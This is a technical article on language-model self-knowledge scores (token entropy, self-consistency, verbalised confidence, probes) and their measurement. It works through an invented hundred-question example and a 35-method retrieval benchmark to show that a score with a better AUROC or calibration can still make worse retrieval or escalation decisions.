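# Whether better-calibrated self-knowledge scores yield better retrieval and escalation decisions

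## Self-knowledge scores and how they decide when to retrieve or escalate

A self-knowledge score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates whether a language model's unaided answer to a question is correct. The score is useful because models write fluent answers whether or not they learned the relevant fact in training. If the score is high, the system keeps the model's answer. If it is low, the system can retrieve (search for documents and give them to the model along with the question) or escalate (pass the question to a stronger model or a person). The gate is the rule that chooses one of these actions based on the score, and the help is whatever the system can turn to, such as a document search, a stronger model or a person.

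Researchers mostly judge these scores by how closely they track the correctness of the answers, while operators care about how many final answers are correct and what they cost. Several recent experiments cast doubt on the assumption that better scores lead to better decisions about when to retrieve or escalate.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models could estimate P(True), the probability that an answer they had just written was correct. It also showed that models could be trained to estimate, before writing any answer, P(IK), for "I know", the probability that they would get a question right. Later that year, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found that retrieval helps most with questions about little-known people, places and works and can hurt with famous ones, so it introduced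 a gate that retrieves only for the little-known ones.

### Where the number comes from

At every step a model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. The simplest scores are the likelihood of the whole answer and the average per token, which keeps long answers from scoring low because of their length. Another score is entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits; four tokens at 0.25 each give 2 bits. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) includes both the average and the maximum of these entropies over an answer among its scores. All of these scores require access to the token probabilities but no further model call. Their weakness is that they depend on how an answer is worded. "Washington"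 and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a reader, but the probability is split between them.

Sampling avoids that problem. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that match. If eight out of ten name the same city, the score is 0.8. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. Both methods take more compute because the model runs several times per question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses four samples per question by default and 32 on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

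Another score is stated confidence, which comes from asking the model how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and divides that number by 100. P(True) is similar, but the prompt offers "True" and "False" as lettered options, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True". Getting a stated confidence requires one short extra call. *CLSGen* (2026) notes in its review of the field that stated confidence tends towards systematic overconfidence.

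The remaining method is to train a predictor. Researchers run the model on a large set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a second, usually much smaller, model to predict the mark. Its input can be the text of the question or the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while reading. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) this way, using 30 sampled answers per question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, taken after the model had read the question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. A trained probe takes very little compute to run, and the system can use it to avoid generating answers it would discard.

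Nobody has settled which kind of score is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one comparison that favours stated confidence over sampled probabilities, another that favours agreement among samples over stated confidence, and a third that favours token probabilities on less common questions. It also finds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

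### A question passes through the gate

Suppose someone asks who directed an obscure film. In a retrieval gate that works from a draft, the model first answers without searching, using one model call. If the draft's average token probability is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.6, the gate calls the retriever once. The model then answers again with the retrieved passage in its prompt. This second model call takes more compute because the prompt is longer. If the draft had scored 0.8, the user would have received it without a search or a second model call.

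A system that always searches needs no draft, so each question costs one search and one long-prompt answer. A drafting gate that searches on a fraction *r* of the questions averages 1 + *r* model calls and *r* searches per question. It is cheaper only if a draft costs less than (1 − *r*) times the combined price of a search and a long-prompt answer. If a draft costs 1 and the search with its answer costs 3, the gate saves money only if it skips the search on more than a third of the questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore count model calls and retriever calls separately, and they criticize earlier work for often counting only the searches.

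Gates that use only the question avoid the problem. Mallen and colleagues used the Wikipedia page views of the person or thing in the question to decide when to retrieve. Page views are a stand-in for how often the topic comes up on the web, and so for how likely the model is to have memorised it, but they don't measure the model itself. This gate cut the GPT-3 API bill by half.

A two-model cascade works like a retrieval gate, but it escalates to a larger model instead of a search engine. Suppose a small model answers a multiple-choice question and gives option B a probability of 0.41 and option C 0.38. Because 0.41 is below the gate's threshold of 0.6, the question goes to the large model, which picks C. The user sees C, and the operator pays for both models. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the average cost per question as $C_s + qC_\ell$, where $C_s$ and $C_\ell$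 are the prices of the small and large model and *q* is the share of questions that escalate. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, escalating 30% of questions costs 4 units per question on average, compared with 10 for sending everything straight to the large model. If more than 90% escalate, the cascade costs more. The alternative is routing, which picks one model before any of them has answered. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) makes this distinction between cascades and routing.

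### Three ways to set the threshold

Some thresholds are fixed in advance. Kadavath and colleagues looked at the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5. The cascade in *CascadeLedger* (2026) calls its small service first, uses an acceptance threshold of 0.75, and checks a declared budget before each call. Using a fixed threshold this way assumes that each score matches the probability that the answer is right. If answers scored 0.75 are right only half the time, the threshold will let through many errors.

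Researchers tune other cut-offs on a development set of held-out questions with known answers. Mallen and colleagues chose the popularity cut-off that gave the highest final accuracy on their development set, separately for each of 16 relationship types like "director" or "place of birth". Tuning corrects for scores that are consistently too high, because the cut-off rises with them. It also fits the cut-off to the kind of question in the development set.

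A budget can also set the threshold. An operator who can escalate only a quarter of the questions escalates the quarter with the lowest self-knowledge scores, so only the order of the scores matters, not their values. Wang and colleagues compute their escalation score on a calibration set and use a quantile to place the threshold so that the desired share of questions lies above it. Their score is high where escalation looks worthwhile, so the questions above the threshold are escalated. When questions are escalated to people, the budget is working time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models human experts with limited capacity, in a setting where the model's accuracy at a given confidence level is unknown beforehand and can be learned only from the questions handed to the experts.

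### Measuring the score against correctness

Three measures are the most common in the literature. All three are intrinsic, meaning they compare the score with the correctness of the unaided answer, regardless of what any gate does with the score. Ten invented answers are enough to show how they work.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
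| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and a tie counts as half. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for chance.

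Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the values are honest as probabilities. One sorts the answers into bins of similar score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, but two bins are enough for ten answers. The five answers with the highest scores have a mean score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.05. The five with the lowest scores have a mean score of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.2, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.125.

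The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the score and the outcome, with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

For the ten answers it is 0.174. Lower is better, and the measure responds both to the ordering and to the values.

AUROC and ECE can change independently. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.84, because the order stays the same, but raises the ECE to about 0.19. Giving all ten answers a score of 0.5 lowers the ECE to zero, but it also lowers the AUROC to 0.5, so a gate can't use the scores to distinguish between questions. Researchers recalibrate scores after training by fitting a mapping that brings them into line with observed accuracy. If the mapping preserves the order of the scores, the AUROC doesn't change.

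Real scores show the same split between AUROC and Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) classifier only on trivia. On held-out trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 and its Brier score was 0.151. On arithmetic, its AUROC was higher (0.928) but its Brier score was worse (0.194). On LAMBADA, a story-completion task, it gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

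An AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests has an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A stronger model does not necessarily yield a better self-knowledge score. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

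### Measuring what the gate achieves

Downstream measures start from the final answers. Write $R_i = 1$ if the gate calls for help on question *i* and 0 if it does not, and let $Y_i$ and $Y_i'$ be 1 when the answer without help and the answer with help, respectively, are correct. Final accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[(1-R_i)\,Y_i + R_i\,Y_i'\bigr],$$

which is the formula Wang and colleagues use for their cascade. Next to it belongs the number of calls. The downstream gain of a score is the change in accuracy, cost or both when the score controls the gate.

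Mallen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on their PopQA questions with and without a retrieved passage. It answered 24% of the questions correctly in both cases and 49% incorrectly in both. Retrieval corrected wrong answers on 17% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 10%, mostly because the retrieved passage did not contain the answer. GPT-3 therefore scores 34% if it never retrieves and 41% if it always does.

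A gate that retrieves on a random 40% of questions would score 36.8%, on the line between the two fixed policies. A gate that uses a self-knowledge score has to beat that figure with the same number of calls. Without this comparison, a gate can look better just because it retrieves more often. An oracle gate, an imaginary one that always chooses correctly, would score 51% and would need to search on only the 17% of questions that retrieval repairs. The headroom is the distance from the oracle to the better of the two fixed policies, here ten points. It always equals the smaller of the repaired and the spoiled share, so where retrieval rarely spoils an answer, even a perfect self-knowledge score can add almost no accuracy, though it can still save calls.

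The best version of the popularity gate reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method without a gate. When the gate skipped the search, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage, so the 51% is not exactly its upper limit.

### Why a better score should make a better gate

A gate should base its decision on how much help would benefit each question, which is the probability of a correct answer with help minus the probability without it. A self-knowledge score estimates only the second probability. If the help is always right, though, the benefit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the unaided answer is correct, so the questions with the lowest *p* benefit most. In that case, a score with a higher AUROC ranks more of the wrong answers first for help, and the same number of calls corrects more errors.

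Under the same assumption, calibration lets the operator calculate the threshold from prices, without tuning. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents and an escalation costs 10 cents, escalation pays whenever 1 − *p* exceeds 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* describes a similar method, Kotte's UCCI, which converts uncertainty into an error probability for each question and comes with a proof that thresholds on that probability are cost-optimal under stated assumptions.

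Much of the field expects better scores to lead to better decisions. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of systems that act on confidence, calls a good score a prerequisite for control, though not the goal. Lugoloobi and colleagues go further, concluding that reliable estimates of difficulty matter more than a sophisticated routing rule. Their probes routed questions among a pool of models and matched the best single model on MATH, a set of competition problems, at up to 70% lower cost. Because that saving is measured against a single model, it is good evidence that routing with a usable score is better than not routing, but weaker evidence that raising the AUROC of a score already in use would save more.

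Whether a better score leads to better decisions depends on how reliably retrieval or the larger model gives correct answers. Wang and colleagues point out that ranking questions by the small model's chance of error is justified only under restrictive conditions, such as when the large model corrects every error it receives and never overturns a correct answer. Retrieval on PopQA fell far short of this. It corrected about a quarter of GPT-3's wrong answers and spoiled nearly a third of its right ones. When help is this unreliable, using the score with the higher AUROC can leave the system with fewer correct answers.

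## A worked example in which the better score makes the worse decisions

A gate that calls for help only when the call is worth its price must compare $p(x)$, the chance that the model answers question $x$ correctly on its own, with $q(x)$, the chance that the system answers it correctly with help. Let $c$ be the price of one call divided by the value of a correct answer. At the earlier prices of 50 cents for a correct answer and 10 cents for a call, $c$ is 0.2.

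Without help, the expected loss on a question is $1 - p(x)$, the chance of a wrong answer. With help, it is $1 - q(x) + c$. Help is therefore the better choice when

$$1 - q(x) + c < 1 - p(x), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q(x) - p(x) > c.$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule does better in a cascade of two classifiers with a fixed price per call. They also show that, under mild assumptions, every cap on the share of escalated questions corresponds to some price $c$. An operator limited to 20 calls should therefore use them on the 20 questions with the largest $q - p$. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between $q - p$ and $c$, so mistakes do little harm when $q - p$ is close to $c$.

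Nobody knows $q(x)$ before making the call, and calling for help on every question defeats the purpose of the gate. Most gates therefore use only an estimate of $p(x)$ and call for help when it is below a threshold. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which examines routing from small to large models across tasks and languages, states the assumption behind this rule, which is that low confidence has to indicate errors that the larger model can correct.

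### When a low score is reason enough

The shortcut is exactly right if $q$ is the same for every question. The rule then becomes $p(x) < q - c$. If $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.7 when help is right 90% of the time and 0.5 when it is right 70% of the time. The operator needs to know how often the help is right overall, but not how likely it is to be right on a particular question.

If the help is always right, $q$ is 1 and the threshold is $1 - c$, or 0.8 when $c = 0.2$. This is Chow's rule, from work on classifiers that may reject an input instead of labelling it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formally states that the classifier should reject an input when the probability of the most likely class is at most $1 - c$. Because a rejection in that setting costs $c$ and never produces an error, Jitkrittum and colleagues treat it as a cascade with a perfect second model. According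 to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow worked out the best classifier in 1957 both for a fixed cost per rejection and for a cap on the rejection rate.

Constant $q$ is more than the shortcut needs. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it is enough for $p$ and $p - q$ to put the questions in the same order. The help may do worse on hard questions, provided that its accuracy falls more slowly than the model's own. Say the model is right 80% of the time on one kind of question and the help 90%, while on a harder kind the figures are 30% and 60%. The benefits are 0.1 and 0.3, so the lower score still goes with the larger benefit. Now add a third kind, on which both are right 10% of the time. Its score is the lowest of all and its benefit is zero. (With one fixed price the requirement is weaker still: a single threshold on $p$ has to separate the questions where help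 pays from those where it doesn't.)

The same researchers built three settings in which the condition fails, all with image classifiers. In the first, the second network trained on every dog picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but on only a small fraction of the other pictures. A gate based on the first network's confidence sent the second network non-dog pictures, which it classified poorly. In the second setting, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in a smaller collection. Both networks were at chance on those classes, so escalation cost money without improving accuracy. In the third, some classes were rare in training and common in testing, and the two networks handled them differently.

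In each setting, they also trained a small extra network that used only the first classifier's output probabilities to estimate whether the second classifier would be correct, or how much better it would do than the first. Gates that used these estimates were more accurate than confidence gates over much of the range of escalation rates. Where the second classifier was a good generalist, confidence did about as well. So the experiments support the theory, though the researchers designed the failures themselves and didn't test language models. The extra network also overfit when they gave the dog specialist 8% of the other pictures.

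There is reason to expect the same failure in language models. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, divide questions into easy ones that both the small and large models answer, middling ones that only the large model answers, and hard ones that neither answers. Escalation helps most on the middling questions, but a gate that escalates the lowest scores first starts with the hard ones. They ranked the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by the number of steps in the reference solution. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance, for picking out the questions that escalation would fix. The result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a ranking that allowed for a peak in the middle reached only 0.499. The number of steps may just be a poor measure of difficulty on that benchmark.

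### One hundred questions

The following invented set has all three kinds of question. Type A questions are about well-known facts, for which a search occasionally returns a misleading passage. Type B questions are about facts that the documents contain but the model mostly lacks. Type C questions can't be answered from the model or the documents, except by an occasional lucky guess.

| Type | Questions | Right alone ($p$) | Right with retrieval ($q$) | Benefit | Score 1 | Score 2 |
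|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| C | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

A system that never retrieves gets 45 + 9 + 2 = 56 questions right on average. One that always retrieves gets 42.5 + 21 + 2 = 65.5. The best policy based on type retrieves only for B, which takes 30 searches and gets 68 right.

Score 1 gives each type its true probability of a right answer. Score 2 gives B and C the same value, 0.22, their combined accuracy without help (11 right out of 50). Both scores have zero calibration error. Of the 2,464 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, score 1 ranks the right answer higher in 2,142 and score 2 in 2,082 (ties count as half), so the AUROCs are 0.869 and 0.845. Score 1 also has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.126 against 0.131. Anyone choosing between the two by testing them against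 correctness would choose score 1.

Each score now controls a gate that selects the lowest-scoring questions first and breaks ties at random. The table gives the expected number of correct answers out of 100.

| Searches | Random choice | Score 1 | Score 2 | Ranked by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| 30 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 68.0 |
| 40 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
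| 50 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

With 50 searches, both gates cover all of B and C, so the choice of score makes no difference. With 20 searches, the gate using score 1 puts all 20 on type C, where they change nothing, and the system stays at 56, which is worse than choosing the questions at random. The gate using score 2 spreads its 20 searches over B and C, so about 12 land on B, where each adds an average of 0.4 of a right answer. Score 1 differs from score 2 only in showing that the model does worse on C than on B. This is accurate, but it leads a gate that searches the lowest-scored questions first to waste its searches on C.

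An operator who knew the whole first table could make better use of score 1 by searching only when it lies between 0.2 and 0.5. That gate picks out type B exactly and reaches 68 with 30 searches, which no gate on score 2 can do. The bad decisions therefore come from combining score 1 with the rule "lowest first". *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that escalation helped most at intermediate difficulty, then tested a similar middle-interval gate with two small models and GPT-5.5 as the stronger one, escalating 10% or 20% of the questions. The improvements over simpler gates were modest in most settings. Finding the right interval also requires a sample of questions answered both with and without help, which many operators don't have.

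At the prices from the start of the section, 50 cents per right answer and 10 cents per search, never retrieving earns \$28.00 on the hundred questions and always retrieving earns \$22.75. Chow's threshold of 0.8 sends types B and C to the search engine and earns \$29.00. The rule $q - p > 0.2$ sends only type B and earns \$31.00, which is \$2.00 more because it avoids 20 wasted searches on type C.

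A common-sense check would not catch this. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tests cascades for scoring educational assessments, lists two conditions for escalation to improve results: the small model must do worse on the escalated cases than on the ones it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated cases. Chow's gate meets both. The model alone gets 22% of B and C right, against 90% of A, and retrieval raises the 22% to 46%. Accuracy rises on average over the 50 searches even though 20 of them achieve nothing.

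The difference between the two scores also has an exact form. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, takes the accuracy gain of a score-based gate over random escalation and averages it over all escalation rates. For a cascade of two models, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the accuracies without and with help, the average gain is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

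$\text{AUROC}_1$ is the usual AUROC. $\text{AUROC}_2$ compares the same score with the correctness of the answer with help, and it enters the average gain with a minus sign. In the example, $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.795 for score 1 and 0.716 for score 2. The average gain is 9.1 − 6.7 = 2.4 percentage points for score 1 and 8.5 − 4.9 = 3.6 for score 2. Score 1 is 0.6 points ahead on the first term and 1.8 behind on the second, because retrieval does worst on the questions that are hardest for the model.

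The effect can be large at realistic accuracies. Bouchard simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's own correctness, but varied how much they reflected difficulty shared by all the models. As the scores reflected more of this shared difficulty, the gain over random escalation at the first step of the cascade fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the MATH problems, it fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than random escalation.

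### Overconfidence and the threshold

Both scores so far have been perfectly calibrated. An overconfident version of score 1 might assign 0.95 to type A, 0.75 to type B and 0.60 to type C. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26, which is severe. It ranks the questions in the same order as score 1, so its AUROC is still 0.869.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, no question falls below the threshold, so the gate never retrieves and the system gets 56 right. Recalibration restores the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so the same threshold sends B and C to the search engine and the system gets 68 right. But keeping the overconfident values and moving the threshold to 0.8 sends the same 50 questions and also gets 68 right. An experiment that compared the gate before and after recalibration, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, would therefore show a gain of 12 right answers from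 calibration, but that gain would disappear if the threshold for the overconfident values were tuned.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions whose payoff depends on one uncertain outcome (a gate with constant $q$ is such a case). Recalibrating the score and then applying the ideal threshold gives the best decisions anyone can make from the score alone. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, a shifted threshold on the raw score gives the same decisions. Both methods require the operator to know how accuracy varies with the score. Recalibration has the advantage of also working when accuracy sometimes falls as the score rises.

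Their analysis also explains why the size of the calibration error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Miscalibration does harm only on questions whose raw and recalibrated values lead to different decisions. Suppose a version of score 1 gives the three types 0.90, 0.51 and 0.10. Its calibration error is only 0.063, but at a threshold of 0.5 the gate searches only on type C questions, and the system gets 56 right. Another version gives 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40. Its error is twice as large, 0.13, but the system gets 68 right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule. At a rejection cost of 0.2, every probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, so it doesn't matter whether a probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

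### Why recalibration leaves the curve where it is

The second table would look the same for the overconfident version of score 1. If $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then $s(x) < t$ exactly when $g(s(x)) < g(t)$, so each threshold on the old values has a matching threshold on the new values that selects the same questions. Sweeping the threshold therefore traces the same curve of accuracy against number of calls. Recalibration of this kind can move a gate along the curve, as it did at the threshold of 0.5, but it can't raise the curve. It makes no difference to an operator with a fixed budget. With 20 searches, score 1 gets 56 questions right both before and after recalibration.

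Some recalibration methods are not strictly increasing. *Probability calibration*, a guide in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes two recalibration methods. The sigmoid method fits a smooth S-shaped curve and keeps the ranking of the questions. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases but can give the same value to questions that had different scores, which can change the AUROC.

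In the example, this could happen if the fitting set were small and the model happened to get a larger share of type C right than of type B. Isotonic regression would then merge the two types into one step, much as score 2 does. The AUROC would fall from 0.869 to 0.845, and the gate with 20 searches would improve from 56 to 60.8.

Merging also explains why a well-calibrated score can be of little use for decisions. In the extreme case, a score that gives every question the same value can have zero calibration error, but the gate can then only choose at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the avoidable error of a score into the part due to miscalibration and a "grouping loss", which arises when a score gives the same value to cases with different true probabilities. Recalibration removes only the first part. To separate B from C again, score 2 would need new information about the questions,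 for instance from further training.

The AUROC also has a weakness, because it summarises all possible thresholds while a gate uses only one. In the example, score 1's lead comes from pairs with a right answer of type B and a wrong one of type C, but a gate that searches for all of B and C does not use that distinction. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that if all cost ratios are equally likely, the appropriate measure depends on how the operator sets the threshold. It is accuracy for a fixed threshold, the Brier score for a threshold read directly from the costs, and the AUROC for a threshold set by choosing what share of cases to act on.

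They illustrate this with two models. The first has an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, and the second has an AUROC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. The table gives each model's expected loss, where lower is better.

| How the threshold is set | AUROC 0.79, Brier 0.33 | AUROC 0.67, Brier 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By share of cases | 0.188 | 0.248 |

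The model with the much higher AUROC does worse in two of the three cases. But it has the lowest loss of all, so an operator who can choose the share of cases should prefer it.

However, matching the measure to the threshold would not have corrected the choice between score 1 and score 2, because the losses that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyse come from mistaking a right answer for a wrong one or the reverse, and don't include $q(x)$. Score 1 has the better AUROC and Brier score, and the two scores tie at a threshold of 0.5. None of the three measures would lead an operator with 20 searches to pick score 2, even though it gets almost five more questions right.

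## Thirty-five retrieval methods compared on six question sets

In the invented example, retrieval did worst on the questions where the model did worst, so the score with the higher AUROC worked less well as a gate for retrieval. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the broadest set of real measurements on this question. They tested 35 methods for deciding when to search, all on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (a small open model from Meta), and recorded final accuracy, efficiency and AUROC for most of them.

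The researchers used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA are single-hop, meaning one fact usually answers the question. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue are multi-hop, meaning the questions require combining several facts. Every method searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. For the AUROC, the researchers labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly without retrieval.

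### Eight pipelines and 27 scores

Eight of the methods are complete pipelines from earlier papers. They differ both in how they decide whether to search and in what they do once they decide to.

FLARE checks token probabilities as the model writes. When one falls below a threshold, it searches, has the model rewrite the answer using the results, and continues until the next uncertain token. DRAGIN does the same but ignores words such as "the" and "of", and it builds each new search query from keywords chosen using the model's attention weights. SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activations and searches when the estimate exceeds a threshold. It then reorders the retrieved snippets and keeps the one that lowers the uncertainty most.

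Rowen measures disagreement between answers. One version compares the model's answers to variants of the question in English and Chinese, another compares the model's answers with those of a second model, and a third adds the two disagreement scores together. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate trained classifier, not the model itself, to read the question and choose no search, one search or several rounds. For several rounds it uses IRCoT, the eighth pipeline, which has no confidence gate and alternates between a sentence of reasoning and a new search until the reasoning contains an answer or it reaches eight rounds.

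The other 27 methods are uncertainty scores, all attached to the same simple drafting gate, which searches at most once per question. Sixteen scores come from token probabilities, seven from agreement among sampled answers and three from activations, and the last combines all the others. To turn each score into a decision, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on it, from a plain threshold to a small neural network, and reported whichever gave the best downstream result.

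If two of the 27 scores lead to different accuracies, the difference comes from the scores or their classifiers, but a difference between two pipelines could come from almost any part of them.

### What retrieval could add

The table gives accuracy in percent. The third and fourth rows pick the best method separately for each dataset.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
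|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Best pipeline | 49.6 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 14.0 |
| Best of the 27 scores | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
| Oracle | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |
| Oracle's searches per question | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

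On every dataset, the oracle's average number of searches per question equals the share of questions that the model gets wrong unaided (55.4% on Natural Questions, 36.4% on TriviaQA). The oracle therefore searches exactly when the unaided answer is wrong, which makes it a gate with perfect self-knowledge and an AUROC of 1.

Such a gate reaches the highest accuracy available to any gate that chooses between the draft and one search. It wastes searches, though, because searching on a question that both routes get wrong costs money without affecting accuracy. On Natural Questions the oracle searches on 55% of the questions, but retrieval corrects the answer on only 16% of all questions, so about seven in ten searches do not help. A gate that knew which answers retrieval would correct would reach the same 60.8% with less than a third of the searches.

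Perfect self-knowledge would help on all six datasets, by 8.2 points on average. Even picking the best of the 27 actual scores separately for each dataset gains only 1.0 point on average over the better fixed policy. Lexical similarity, a score based on how alike the sampled answers are, gains less than half a point on average when used on all six.

The scores do better on cost. Their gates never average more than one search or two model calls per question, whereas DRAGIN averages 4.1 to 6.3 model calls and two to three searches, SeaKR 9.9 to 14.6 model calls, and Rowen between 29 and 80. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple uncertainty scores are often the better choice, and on cost the case is strong. (The counts for agreement-based scores appear to be too low. They equal one draft plus one further answer per search, which leaves out the extra sampled answers. But computing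 all 27 scores together took under an hour, compared with 18 hours for DRAGIN, so the conclusion probably survives.)

### DRAGIN and SeaKR on TriviaQA

The TriviaQA result looks like the strongest evidence against the idea that better self-knowledge gives better decisions. The most accurate pipeline on that set has an AUROC close to chance, and the pipeline with the highest AUROC ranks second or third in accuracy, depending on what one counts.

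| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 63.6 | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | 61.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6 | 0.52 | 4.1 | 2.06 |
| SeaKR | 65.6 | 0.78 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Mean token entropy | 65.0 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| Lexical similarity | 64.6 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

Two other measurements in the same study explain the contrast: how often each method wrongly treated the model as knowing the answer (overconfidence) or not knowing it (underconfidence). On TriviaQA, DRAGIN and SeaKR both have an overconfidence of 0.00 and an underconfidence of 0.64, which equals the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieval. A method that retrieved for every question would have the same scores. This pattern also holds for both methods on the other five datasets.

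SeaKR's score therefore ranks the questions well, but every score falls on the same side of the threshold, so SeaKR searches on every question. Its first decision would be the same whether its AUROC were 0.78 or 0.52. The researchers tried other thresholds but kept the one from the original SeaKR paper because, they write, it gave the best results. Recalibration or a different threshold could use the ranking without changing the AUROC.

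SeaKR's 65.6% therefore reflects the rest of its pipeline more than its ranking. SeaKR gets 23 more questions right out of 500 than always retrieving once. Both systems search once per question, so the improvement must come from other steps, such as reordering snippets and making many additional model calls. On Natural Questions, the same steps lower accuracy. SeaKR has the highest AUROC there (0.64) but the lowest accuracy (40.6%), nine points below a single search for every question.

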